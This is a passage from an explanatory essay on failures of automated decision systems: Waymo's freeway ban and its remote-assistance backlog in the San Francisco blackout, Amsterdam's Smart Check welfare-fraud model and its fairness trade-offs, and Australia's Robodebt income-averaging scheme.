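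On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, starting on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department's spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that these incidents happened after restrictions and corrective actions had been introduced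 in response to incidents on 18 May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The rides had not resumed by 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November, one with a fix ready and one without. The first followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's signals, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed an update for this on 6 November, so its cars could keep using such junctions. The second recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. Until it has one, the only dependable way to protect road workers is to keep the cars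 off freeways.

Waymo's school bus update of November 2025 and its freeway update of June 2026 were both followed by more incidents of the kind they were meant to prevent. California therefore requires evidence before the cars can return to freeways. Potter reports that Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the state has set no timetable. In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

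This evidence will be hard to get from ordinary driving. Of the 16 reported entries into construction zones, 15 happened on just three days. The cars all run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, others are likely to misread it in the same way. Months of uneventful driving may mean only that the cars have not met another closure of the kind that confuses them. Driving through staged closures with many arrangements of cones and signs would be more informative than driving the same number of ordinary freeway miles.

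### Average safety and rare failures

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Potter cites a more recent comparison in which the reduction was 95% for serious crashes and 82% for all crashes with injuries.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human crash rate. But a moderate error in that estimate would not close the gap. If human drivers really have only half as many serious crashes as Waymo assumed, a 90% reduction would shrink to 80%. Anyone who wants to take the cars off the road altogether has to take account of a difference that large, since many of the passengers would travel with human drivers instead.

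*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts this record with California's order. The two are consistent, because a crash rate does not count the times a robotaxi passes a school bus or drives through roadworks without a collision. Waymo says nobody was hurt in its freeway incidents, but California acted because of the danger to the workers, without waiting for a crash.

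The average is also weak evidence about freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers only in 2025 and only in some areas, so its record comes mostly from ordinary streets. Passengers gain the most from a lower crash rate, while road workers and children at bus stops bear the risk of these particular failures. In January, one of the cars struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. That incident did not involve a school bus, and a single injury does not overturn the comparison with human drivers.

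California's order takes both kinds of evidence into account reasonably well. It removes the cars from the roads where they repeatedly endangered people and leaves them on ordinary streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from. The Austin school district's request followed the same logic but was harder to grant, because the dangerous situation arises during ordinary service.

### The San Francisco blackout

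On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

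At some signals, however, a car first asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations early on, out of caution, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Fortune reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five robotaxis at the junction outside his home.

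Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

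### When every car asks at once

A staff that is ample on a normal day can be far too small in a blackout. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On a normal day, each of the 3,000 cars needs an answer once an hour, which makes 50 requests a minute and leaves about two thirds of the agents free at any moment.

Then the power fails in a city with 900 of the cars. The 2,100 cars elsewhere still need 35 answers a minute, which leaves 105 a minute for the city. Each of the city's cars now has to ask for help at a dark signal after every 4 minutes of driving. If they all kept moving, they would send 225 requests a minute.

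They cannot all keep moving, because a car that is waiting for an answer stands still. The agents release 105 cars a minute, and each of these drives for 4 minutes before it has to ask again. So about 105 × 4 = 420 cars are moving at any time, and the other 480 are standing still. In general, once the agents are fully occupied,

$$\text{cars standing still} = N - C\,T$$

where $N$ is the number of cars in the city, $C$ is the number of answers a minute available to them, and $T$ is the number of minutes that a car drives between questions. The average stop lasts 480 ÷ 105 minutes, or a little over four and a half minutes, although each answer still takes an agent only 30 seconds.

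If the cars ask half as often, the number standing still falls by much more than half:

| Cars in the city | Agents | Driving time between questions | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 70 | 4 minutes | 420 | 480 | 4.6 minutes |
| 900 | 70 | 8 minutes | 840 | 60 | 34 seconds |
| 900 | 120 | 4 minutes | 800 | 100 | 30 seconds |
| 450 | 70 | 4 minutes | 400 | 50 | 30 seconds |

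In the last three rows there is almost no queue, and nearly all the stationary cars are stopped while an agent answers their questions. Queues grow quickly once requests exceed what the agents can handle, so a small change around that point makes a large difference.

The example leaves out several things. Requests sometimes bunch together by chance, which lengthens the queue. Some agents are not certified for every kind of question, and a stationary car may block others that don't need help. But the queue would be shorter if some cars resolved their problems while waiting. With Waymo's real request rates, which the company withheld from Markey, an outsider could replace the invented numbers and estimate how large an outage Waymo can handle.

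Most importantly, the cars share the agents. The taxiing aircraft in the run-time assurance demonstration carried its own brakes and monitor, so one aircraft's emergency never used up another's protection. Seventy agents are a good fallback for cars that need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. But a blackout confuses hundreds of cars within minutes, so the agents are least able to keep up when the most cars need help. A company that plans its staffing from the average number of requests will not account for this surge.

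### Fewer questions, fewer cars or a better way to stop

Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of questions its cars asked. It began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, this is a move from the first row of the table to the second. The company also promised better emergency procedures, closer coordination with the city, and updated training for the police and fire services.

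When cars ask fewer questions, more of them cross junctions on the software's judgement alone. How dangerous this is depends on how often an agent would have stopped a car from making a mistake, rather than just confirming what it was about to do. Waymo logs every interaction, so it should be able to work this out, but it has not published the result.

Taking cars off the road also helps, as the last row of the table shows. If half the cars in the city park properly when the queue starts to form, the agents can keep up with the rest. This supports Koopman's argument for suspending service early, because a later order has to reach cars already stuck in junctions. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and will make fewer cars available if necessary. Such a rule takes little effort and does not require anyone to predict what the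 next emergency will be.

A third approach is to improve what a car does while it waits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the definition of the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for an acceptable stop. Smith would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper stopping place while it waits for help. If it halts in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3, the category for systems that rely on a person to take over, is arguably the better description.

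Waymo says in its letter that a car will look for a place to pull over if it cannot maintain a stable connection. In the blackout, by Waymo's account, the problem was slow answers to the cars' requests for help, and some cars stopped where they were. A rule that treats a long wait like a lost connection would at least have a car look for a place to pull over while it can still reach one.

Smith also suspects that the robotaxi industry has poor systems for deciding which requests to answer first. In pictures from San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping a car at the back of such a group achieves nothing until the one at the front moves, so answering requests in order of arrival can waste much of the agents' time. Smith warns that delays can then grow well beyond what the shortage of agents would cause on its own. To avoid this, the dispatch system has to account for which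 cars are blocking others.

None of these measures is enough if the mobile network fails too. More staff and a better queue don't help cars that can't reach their agents, and the company could not order its fleet to park. Each car would have to find a place to stop by itself, at the same time as all the others and on streets that fire engines need. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and roads blocked by the cars themselves. They want to involve local officials, who often know the most about a city's streets but have the least power over the companies.

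## Amsterdam's attempt to make a welfare fraud model fair

People disagree about what makes a welfare fraud model fair, so Amsterdam had to choose a definition before it could test its model, Smart Check. The model scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to need a closer look. The city began designing it in 2019, used it on live applications in 2023 and stopped the project that November.

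Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of whom were migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

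The most detailed analysis of Smart Check is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam gave the investigative newsroom its code and documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for benefits and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payment may have to wait until the investigation ends. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a real problem more often, without bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from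 debt collection.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening.

1. The model read 15 features of an application, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file.
2. It combined them into a risk score between 0 and 1. The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised the score.
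3. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.
4. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, one employee then checked the flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third decided on the benefit.

The city counted on these employees to catch wrong flags, though people do not always catch them. It also left gender, nationality, age and postcode out of the model's 15 features, but other features can act as proxies for them. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for developers, gives the example of a school that removes nationality from its admissions model and still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because postcode is closely related to nationality.

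The training data caused more trouble. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged foreign applicants more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same.

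### Four ways to count wrong flags

Every application falls into one of four classes. True positives (TP) are flagged and worth investigating, and false positives (FP) are flagged but not worth it. True negatives (TN) are rightly left alone, and false negatives (FN) should have had a flag but did not get one. With $N$ for the total number of people in a group, Lighthouse Reports compared the first version of the model on four measures:

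| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | $(TP+FP)/N$ | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | $FP/(TP+FP)$ | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | $FP/N$ | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong (false positive rate) | $FP/(FP+TN)$ | 43.88% | 25.86% |

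The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures. On the second measure it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city's handbook bases the choice of fairness measure on the harm a model's mistakes can do. If a model hands out help, such as a subsidy, the people it overlooks lose most, whereas if it can lead to punishment, the harm comes from wrongly flagging people. Amsterdam therefore set out to equalise the false positive share, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly over the groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too narrowly focused on efficiency.

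The false positive share is also easier to measure. An analyst needs only the size of the group and the outcome of each flag. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged people who had done nothing wrong, which is unknown because nobody investigates them. But the false positive rate is the measure of an honest applicant's risk of a needless investigation.

### Why the measures conflict

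The table also lets us calculate the base rate, the share of each group who had a problem worth investigating. Among non-Dutch applicants, the wrongly flagged were 17.68% of everyone and 43.88% of those who had done nothing wrong. So people who had done nothing wrong made up 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40% of the group, and the base rate was about 60%. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53%, and a base rate of about 47%. Lighthouse Reports does not tie these figures to a particular dataset, but such high base rates fit the past investigations much better than ordinary applications.

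Write $s$ for the share flagged, $d$ for the false discovery rate, $w$ for the false positive share, $f$ for the false positive rate and $p$ for the base rate. Then for any group

$$w = s \times d = (1-p) \times f$$

because both products count the same wrongly flagged people. Suppose the city succeeds completely and $w$ is 15% in both groups. Then $f = w/(1-p)$ is 15 ÷ 0.40, or about 37%, for honest non-Dutch applicants and 15 ÷ 0.53, or 28%, for honest Dutch ones. If the base rates differ, equal shares make the rates unequal, and no amount of skill in building the model changes that. The only way out is a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

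Smart Check was far from that. In these data, 60% of all non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, compared with 67% of those the model flagged. For Dutch applicants, the figures were 47% and 60%.

The identity rules out full equality on all four measures, but a model can come closer to equality on all four at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always" increase it by another. An invented example has a model more accurate than Amsterdam's and 1,000 people in each group, with base rates of 60% and 47%. The model flags 400 non-Dutch applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 360 Dutch applicants, 95 of them wrongly.

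| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Gap (points) | Gap in the first model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40% | 36% | 4 | 18.5 |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 26.4% | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| False positive share | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 17.9% | 7.1 | 18.0 |

Every gap is smaller than before. When Amsterdam corrected its model, the gap in the false discovery rate did grow as the gap in wrong flags shrank, but that result was specific to this model and this correction.

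The conflict also fades when real problems are rare, as they are among ordinary applicants. Suppose the base rates are 7% and 5%, and a model flags 10% of each group and is wrong about 60% of those flags. It then wrongly flags 6% of each group, and the false positive rates are 6.5% and 6.3%, a difference hardly anyone would call unfair. The model does find unequal shares of the real problems, four out of seven in the first group and four out of five in the second. This matters too, because an overlooked error can later become a debt for the applicant. But honest applicants have almost the same protection from wrongful flags in both groups, so the theorem was probably not Amsterdam's main obstacle.

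Biased labels may have been a bigger problem. If an investigator wrongly judged a foreign applicant to be a problem, and the model flags similar applicants, the test counts those flags as correct. All four measures then make the model look fairer than it is.

### Reweighting the training data

Before putting the model into use, the city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

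The city also measured its caseworkers for bias, which few others do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Each case $i$ got its own weight $v_i$ in the average penalty that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

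As before, $\ell$ is the penalty for the gap between the output $f(x_i)$ and the label $y_i$. The developers lowered the weight of non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating and raised the weight of those who had turned out to be fine. For Western applicants, they did the reverse.

Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western applicants have the label "investigation-worthy". A weight of 0.83 makes the 60 non-Western applicants count as 50, and a weight of 1.25 makes the other 40 count as 50 too. Swapping the two weights for Western applicants gives both groups an apparent base rate of 50%. A feature that is useful only because it correlates with nationality then no longer improves the model's predictions, and the model doesn't need anyone's nationality as an input when it scores an application.

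This worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model appeared about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

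Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in early 2023 that comparing broad groups can also hide differences between the smaller groups within them. If a model wrongly flags 15% of migrant women and of Dutch men, but only 5% of migrant men and of Dutch women, then with equal numbers in each group the rate is 10% for migrants, Dutch people, women and men alike. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests a partial remedy on a profile that a Dutch agency used to check student grants. The method searches for bias without data on demographic groups, so nobody has to decide in advance which groups to check, such as parents, but someone still has to judge whether a difference it finds is unfair.

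Weerts (2026) concludes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination. Much depends on what happens after an algorithm flags someone, including whether people can object easily and get a wrong decision put right in time.

### Objections from people on benefits

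The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all of them approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, which has up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

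The council's advice did change the model. After receiving it, the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables, including age, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. But the council's main advice was to have no model at all, and the city went ahead anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal.

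Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that everyone on the council had opposed the plan. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the endless paperwork and its distrustful treatment of people. When the journalists asked her about the bias among caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said the existing system discriminated.

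Surveys elsewhere suggest that this distrust is common. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrong rejection. People on benefits were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Those not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right to appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

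The surveys concern decisions about benefits rather than flags for investigation, and none of the respondents were applicants in Amsterdam. Still, the results give officials reason to doubt that they can guess what recipients would accept, or that an appeals procedure would win recipients over.

### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on real applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's own web pages give April as the start. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

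The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people of other nationalities. Applicants with children also fared worse. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant investigation than those flagged by caseworkers.

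The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the performance is more convincing because it published the underlying data, while the platform gives no figures. Both accounts are still open to doubt, because all the calculations on applicants' data came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so no applicants were screened the old way for a direct comparison.

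"Inconclusive" may well be the right description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women, which is 22% more. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in nearly one pilot in five. A few months of applications showed that the city could not rule out discrimination, but may not have been enough to establish it.

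### What the threshold explains

The rise in investigations has a fairly simple explanation. A risk score means what it meant in the training data, where more than half of the cases were worth investigating. If that share falls, the same score stands for a much smaller chance. Take 50% for the training data and, as a rough stand-in for real applicants, the 7% whom caseworkers flagged. If the cases are otherwise alike, an applicant who scores exactly 0.56 has a real chance $q$ of being worth investigating, where

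$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07/0.93}{0.50/0.50} \approx 0.096$$

so $q$ is about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 for an applicant at the threshold to have an even chance. This is distribution shift of a kind that the developers could have predicted, since they knew both percentages. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

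A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags and probably made the remaining flags more reliable. But a low threshold adds wrong flags in every group, so it doesn't explain why Dutch nationals and women now got more than their share of them. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the reversal may be chance. The pilot's bias was also in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias. That could be a coincidence, but city staff decided which flags had been wrong in both cases, so the pattern may partly reflect their judgement.

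### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

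De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The alderman's reason for stopping, according to the city's platform, was that unintended discrimination could not be excluded with certainty. No learned model can meet that standard, and the caseworkers did not meet it either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, argues that by stopping, the city returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

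Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot a failure because the city followed all the usual advice on responsible AI and still got a model that was biased and no better than its staff. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly that risk profiling by public bodies has systematically led to human rights violations, including in social security. The pilot can also be seen as a success, because the city tested a promising idea on a small scale, found that it did not work and gave it up before it could affect many people.

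The second reading is right about the decision. The city could stop because it had said in advance what the model had to achieve, had measured its caseworkers' performance for comparison, and could send the work straight back to them. Many projects have none of these. Someone in charge was also willing to write off the money already spent.

But some applicants were investigated needlessly, and much of this was avoidable. The British hospitals that tried Google's mammogram AI ran it on current cases without letting it affect anyone's care. Amsterdam had done much the same with its first model, and could have done it again with the reweighted one on applications from 2023. That would probably have exposed the low threshold before it affected any applicants.

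The case is weaker evidence against fair AI in general, because another city might avoid the low threshold, subjective labels and small sample. Nobody has shown, though, that a better-built model would have beaten the caseworkers. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, recommends combining risk profiles with other selection methods, including random samples. Random checks would show what a model misses and keep its training data from consisting only of people already under suspicion, but they would also mean investigating more honest people.

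De Zwart would rather change the task, and asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Such a model might be just as inaccurate and uneven between groups, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

### Why language models are harder still

Smart Check performed one task, using 15 inputs, on applicants from one city. People use general-purpose language models for many tasks, from sorting CVs to answering medical questions. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no developer can make such a model fair in general. Several of its arguments are relevant to cases like Amsterdam's.

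Developers cannot hide sensitive facts from a language model. Amsterdam could leave nationality out of a list of features, but ordinary text contains many clues about its author, and language models can infer a person's age, location and gender from their Reddit posts. Removing the clues often destroys the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, and the sentence makes no sense if Portugal is removed.

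Which facts a model should ignore also depends on the task. Gender should not affect a loan, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant, so a correction that suits a lending model can harm patients if it is used in a medical one. There is also no definite population over which to compare error rates. The paper cites a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population to which someone might apply it. Testing every combination of characteristics is impractical too, because just ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 groups, and all of them would need to be tested again for each use of the model.

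Finally, a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. Suppose two models each flag 10% of every group, and an office investigates only people whom both have flagged. In one group the models flag the same people, so the office investigates 10%. In another the two models' flags are unrelated, so it investigates 1%. Each model passes a test for equal flagging, but people in the first group are ten times as likely to be investigated.

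The word "impossibility" in the paper's title is stronger than these arguments support. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties, and that they have not measured how far a model can satisfy the existing ones. They also think language models may eventually be flexible enough to follow an instruction to be fair in a particular setting. They cite experiments by Ganguli and colleagues (2023) in which simply telling a model to avoid harmful outputs produced impressive results on tests of bias. But they warn that a model that enforces fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

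Their argument is also about general-purpose models, while a welfare office would use one for a single task. If the office used a language model to screen applications, it could still count wrong flags among men, women, parents and foreign nationals, as Amsterdam did. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing in specific settings, and want developers to share data on how people use their models. But the office could not rely on a developer's assurance that the model is fair, because the developer would have tested it on other people and other tasks. The office would have to run its own trial, and repeat it whenever the developer changed the model.

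## Robodebt and the people whom an average did not fit

Amsterdam used its corrected model on real applicants for about three months. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used a much cruder calculation to claim money back from people who had received benefits. The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, applied a fixed rule that assumed people earn their income evenly over time, and it involved no machine learning. The rule is simple enough to show exactly whom an average misrepresents and what happens to them once staff stop checking.

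The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australian Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Even earnings on paper

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) describes how the scheme estimated fortnightly earnings from those figures.

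1. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from the tax office's records.
2. It divided that income evenly over the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported, to find possible overpayments.
4. It asked the person to explain any discrepancy.
5. If the person did not explain it, the department recorded a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight in the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, and nothing in the second half, when they draw benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this looks like A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. Under rules invented for this example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 would cut the benefit by 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510, so each of the 13 fortnightly payments appears to be A$510 too high.

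A second person earns a steady A$1,000 a fortnight all year, draws benefits for the same 13 fortnights and declares no income.

| | Worked half the year | Worked all year and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Real income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged income in each benefit fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$6,630 |
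| Debt according to averaging | A$6,630 | A$6,630 |

The rule is right about the second person and wrong about the first. A set of payslips could distinguish them, but no calculation on the annual total could, just as no admissions model could separate two history graduates with identical records.

The error also tends to make honest people look overpaid. People who draw benefits for part of the year generally do so when they earn little, and averaging moves income from the fortnights when they needed no help into those when they did.

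The calculated debt also depends on the period over which income is averaged. According to Self-Employed Australia, which reproduces parts of the Commission's report, the department often spread the income over whatever employment period the employer had given. With the right dates, the first person's A$26,000 would fall entirely in the first 13 fortnights and create no debt. But accurate dates do not help a casual worker who stays employed all year and works only in some weeks.

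Many recipients had incomes that an average did not fit. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He reports on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that more than 80% of recipients with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

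### Silence as proof of a debt

Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but only "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and with other information that supported the result, according to the Commission's report as quoted by the law journal LSJ. A lawyer quoted in the same article explains that the benefits agency, Centrelink, had to be satisfied that a person had improperly received a benefit in a particular fortnight, and an annual income figure cannot show that.

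Under Robodebt, a recipient's average income was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. This moved the burden of proof from the government to the person it was accusing, who might have to find payslips from years earlier.

The government learned little from a missing reply, as an invented example shows. Suppose the department asks 1,000 people to explain a discrepancy. 300 of them owe money, 700 do not, and 40% of each group do not reply. The department then records 400 debts, of which 280, or 70%, are wrong. Choosing 400 of the 1,000 people at random would, on average, get the same share wrong. A missing reply is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who do not, and people who owe nothing may also fail to reply because they have moved house, fallen ill or lost their payslips.

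According to Beach, the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting their later benefits, taking their tax refunds and collecting from their bank accounts. Some of these people did owe money. When officials later recalculated the debts of one group in the settlement without averaging, they found that the debts were at least as large as the amounts already recovered. The government did have a problem with overpayments, but averaging could not establish who had been overpaid or by how much.

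### Warnings and court cases

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider a person's actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that a debt calculated from an average might be wrong. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation.

The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said it needed no new legislation. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission, as quoted by Beach, found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. Morrison has rejected the finding. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

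Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. An administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but its decisions helped only the people who had appealed, and the government kept using the method. The Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, yet Robodebt ran for almost three more years. The Commission also found that a minister had used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, and that an ombudsman's report on the scheme had been obtained by deception.

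Deanna Amato brought a case in which the Federal Court ordered, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In 2020, the government reduced to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

A separate class action took much longer. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, its lead applicant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands for a debt of more than A$14,000. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The allegation never went to trial, because in 2025 the government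 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

Beach approved that agreement in June 2026. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia says it expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

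### The right to be an exception

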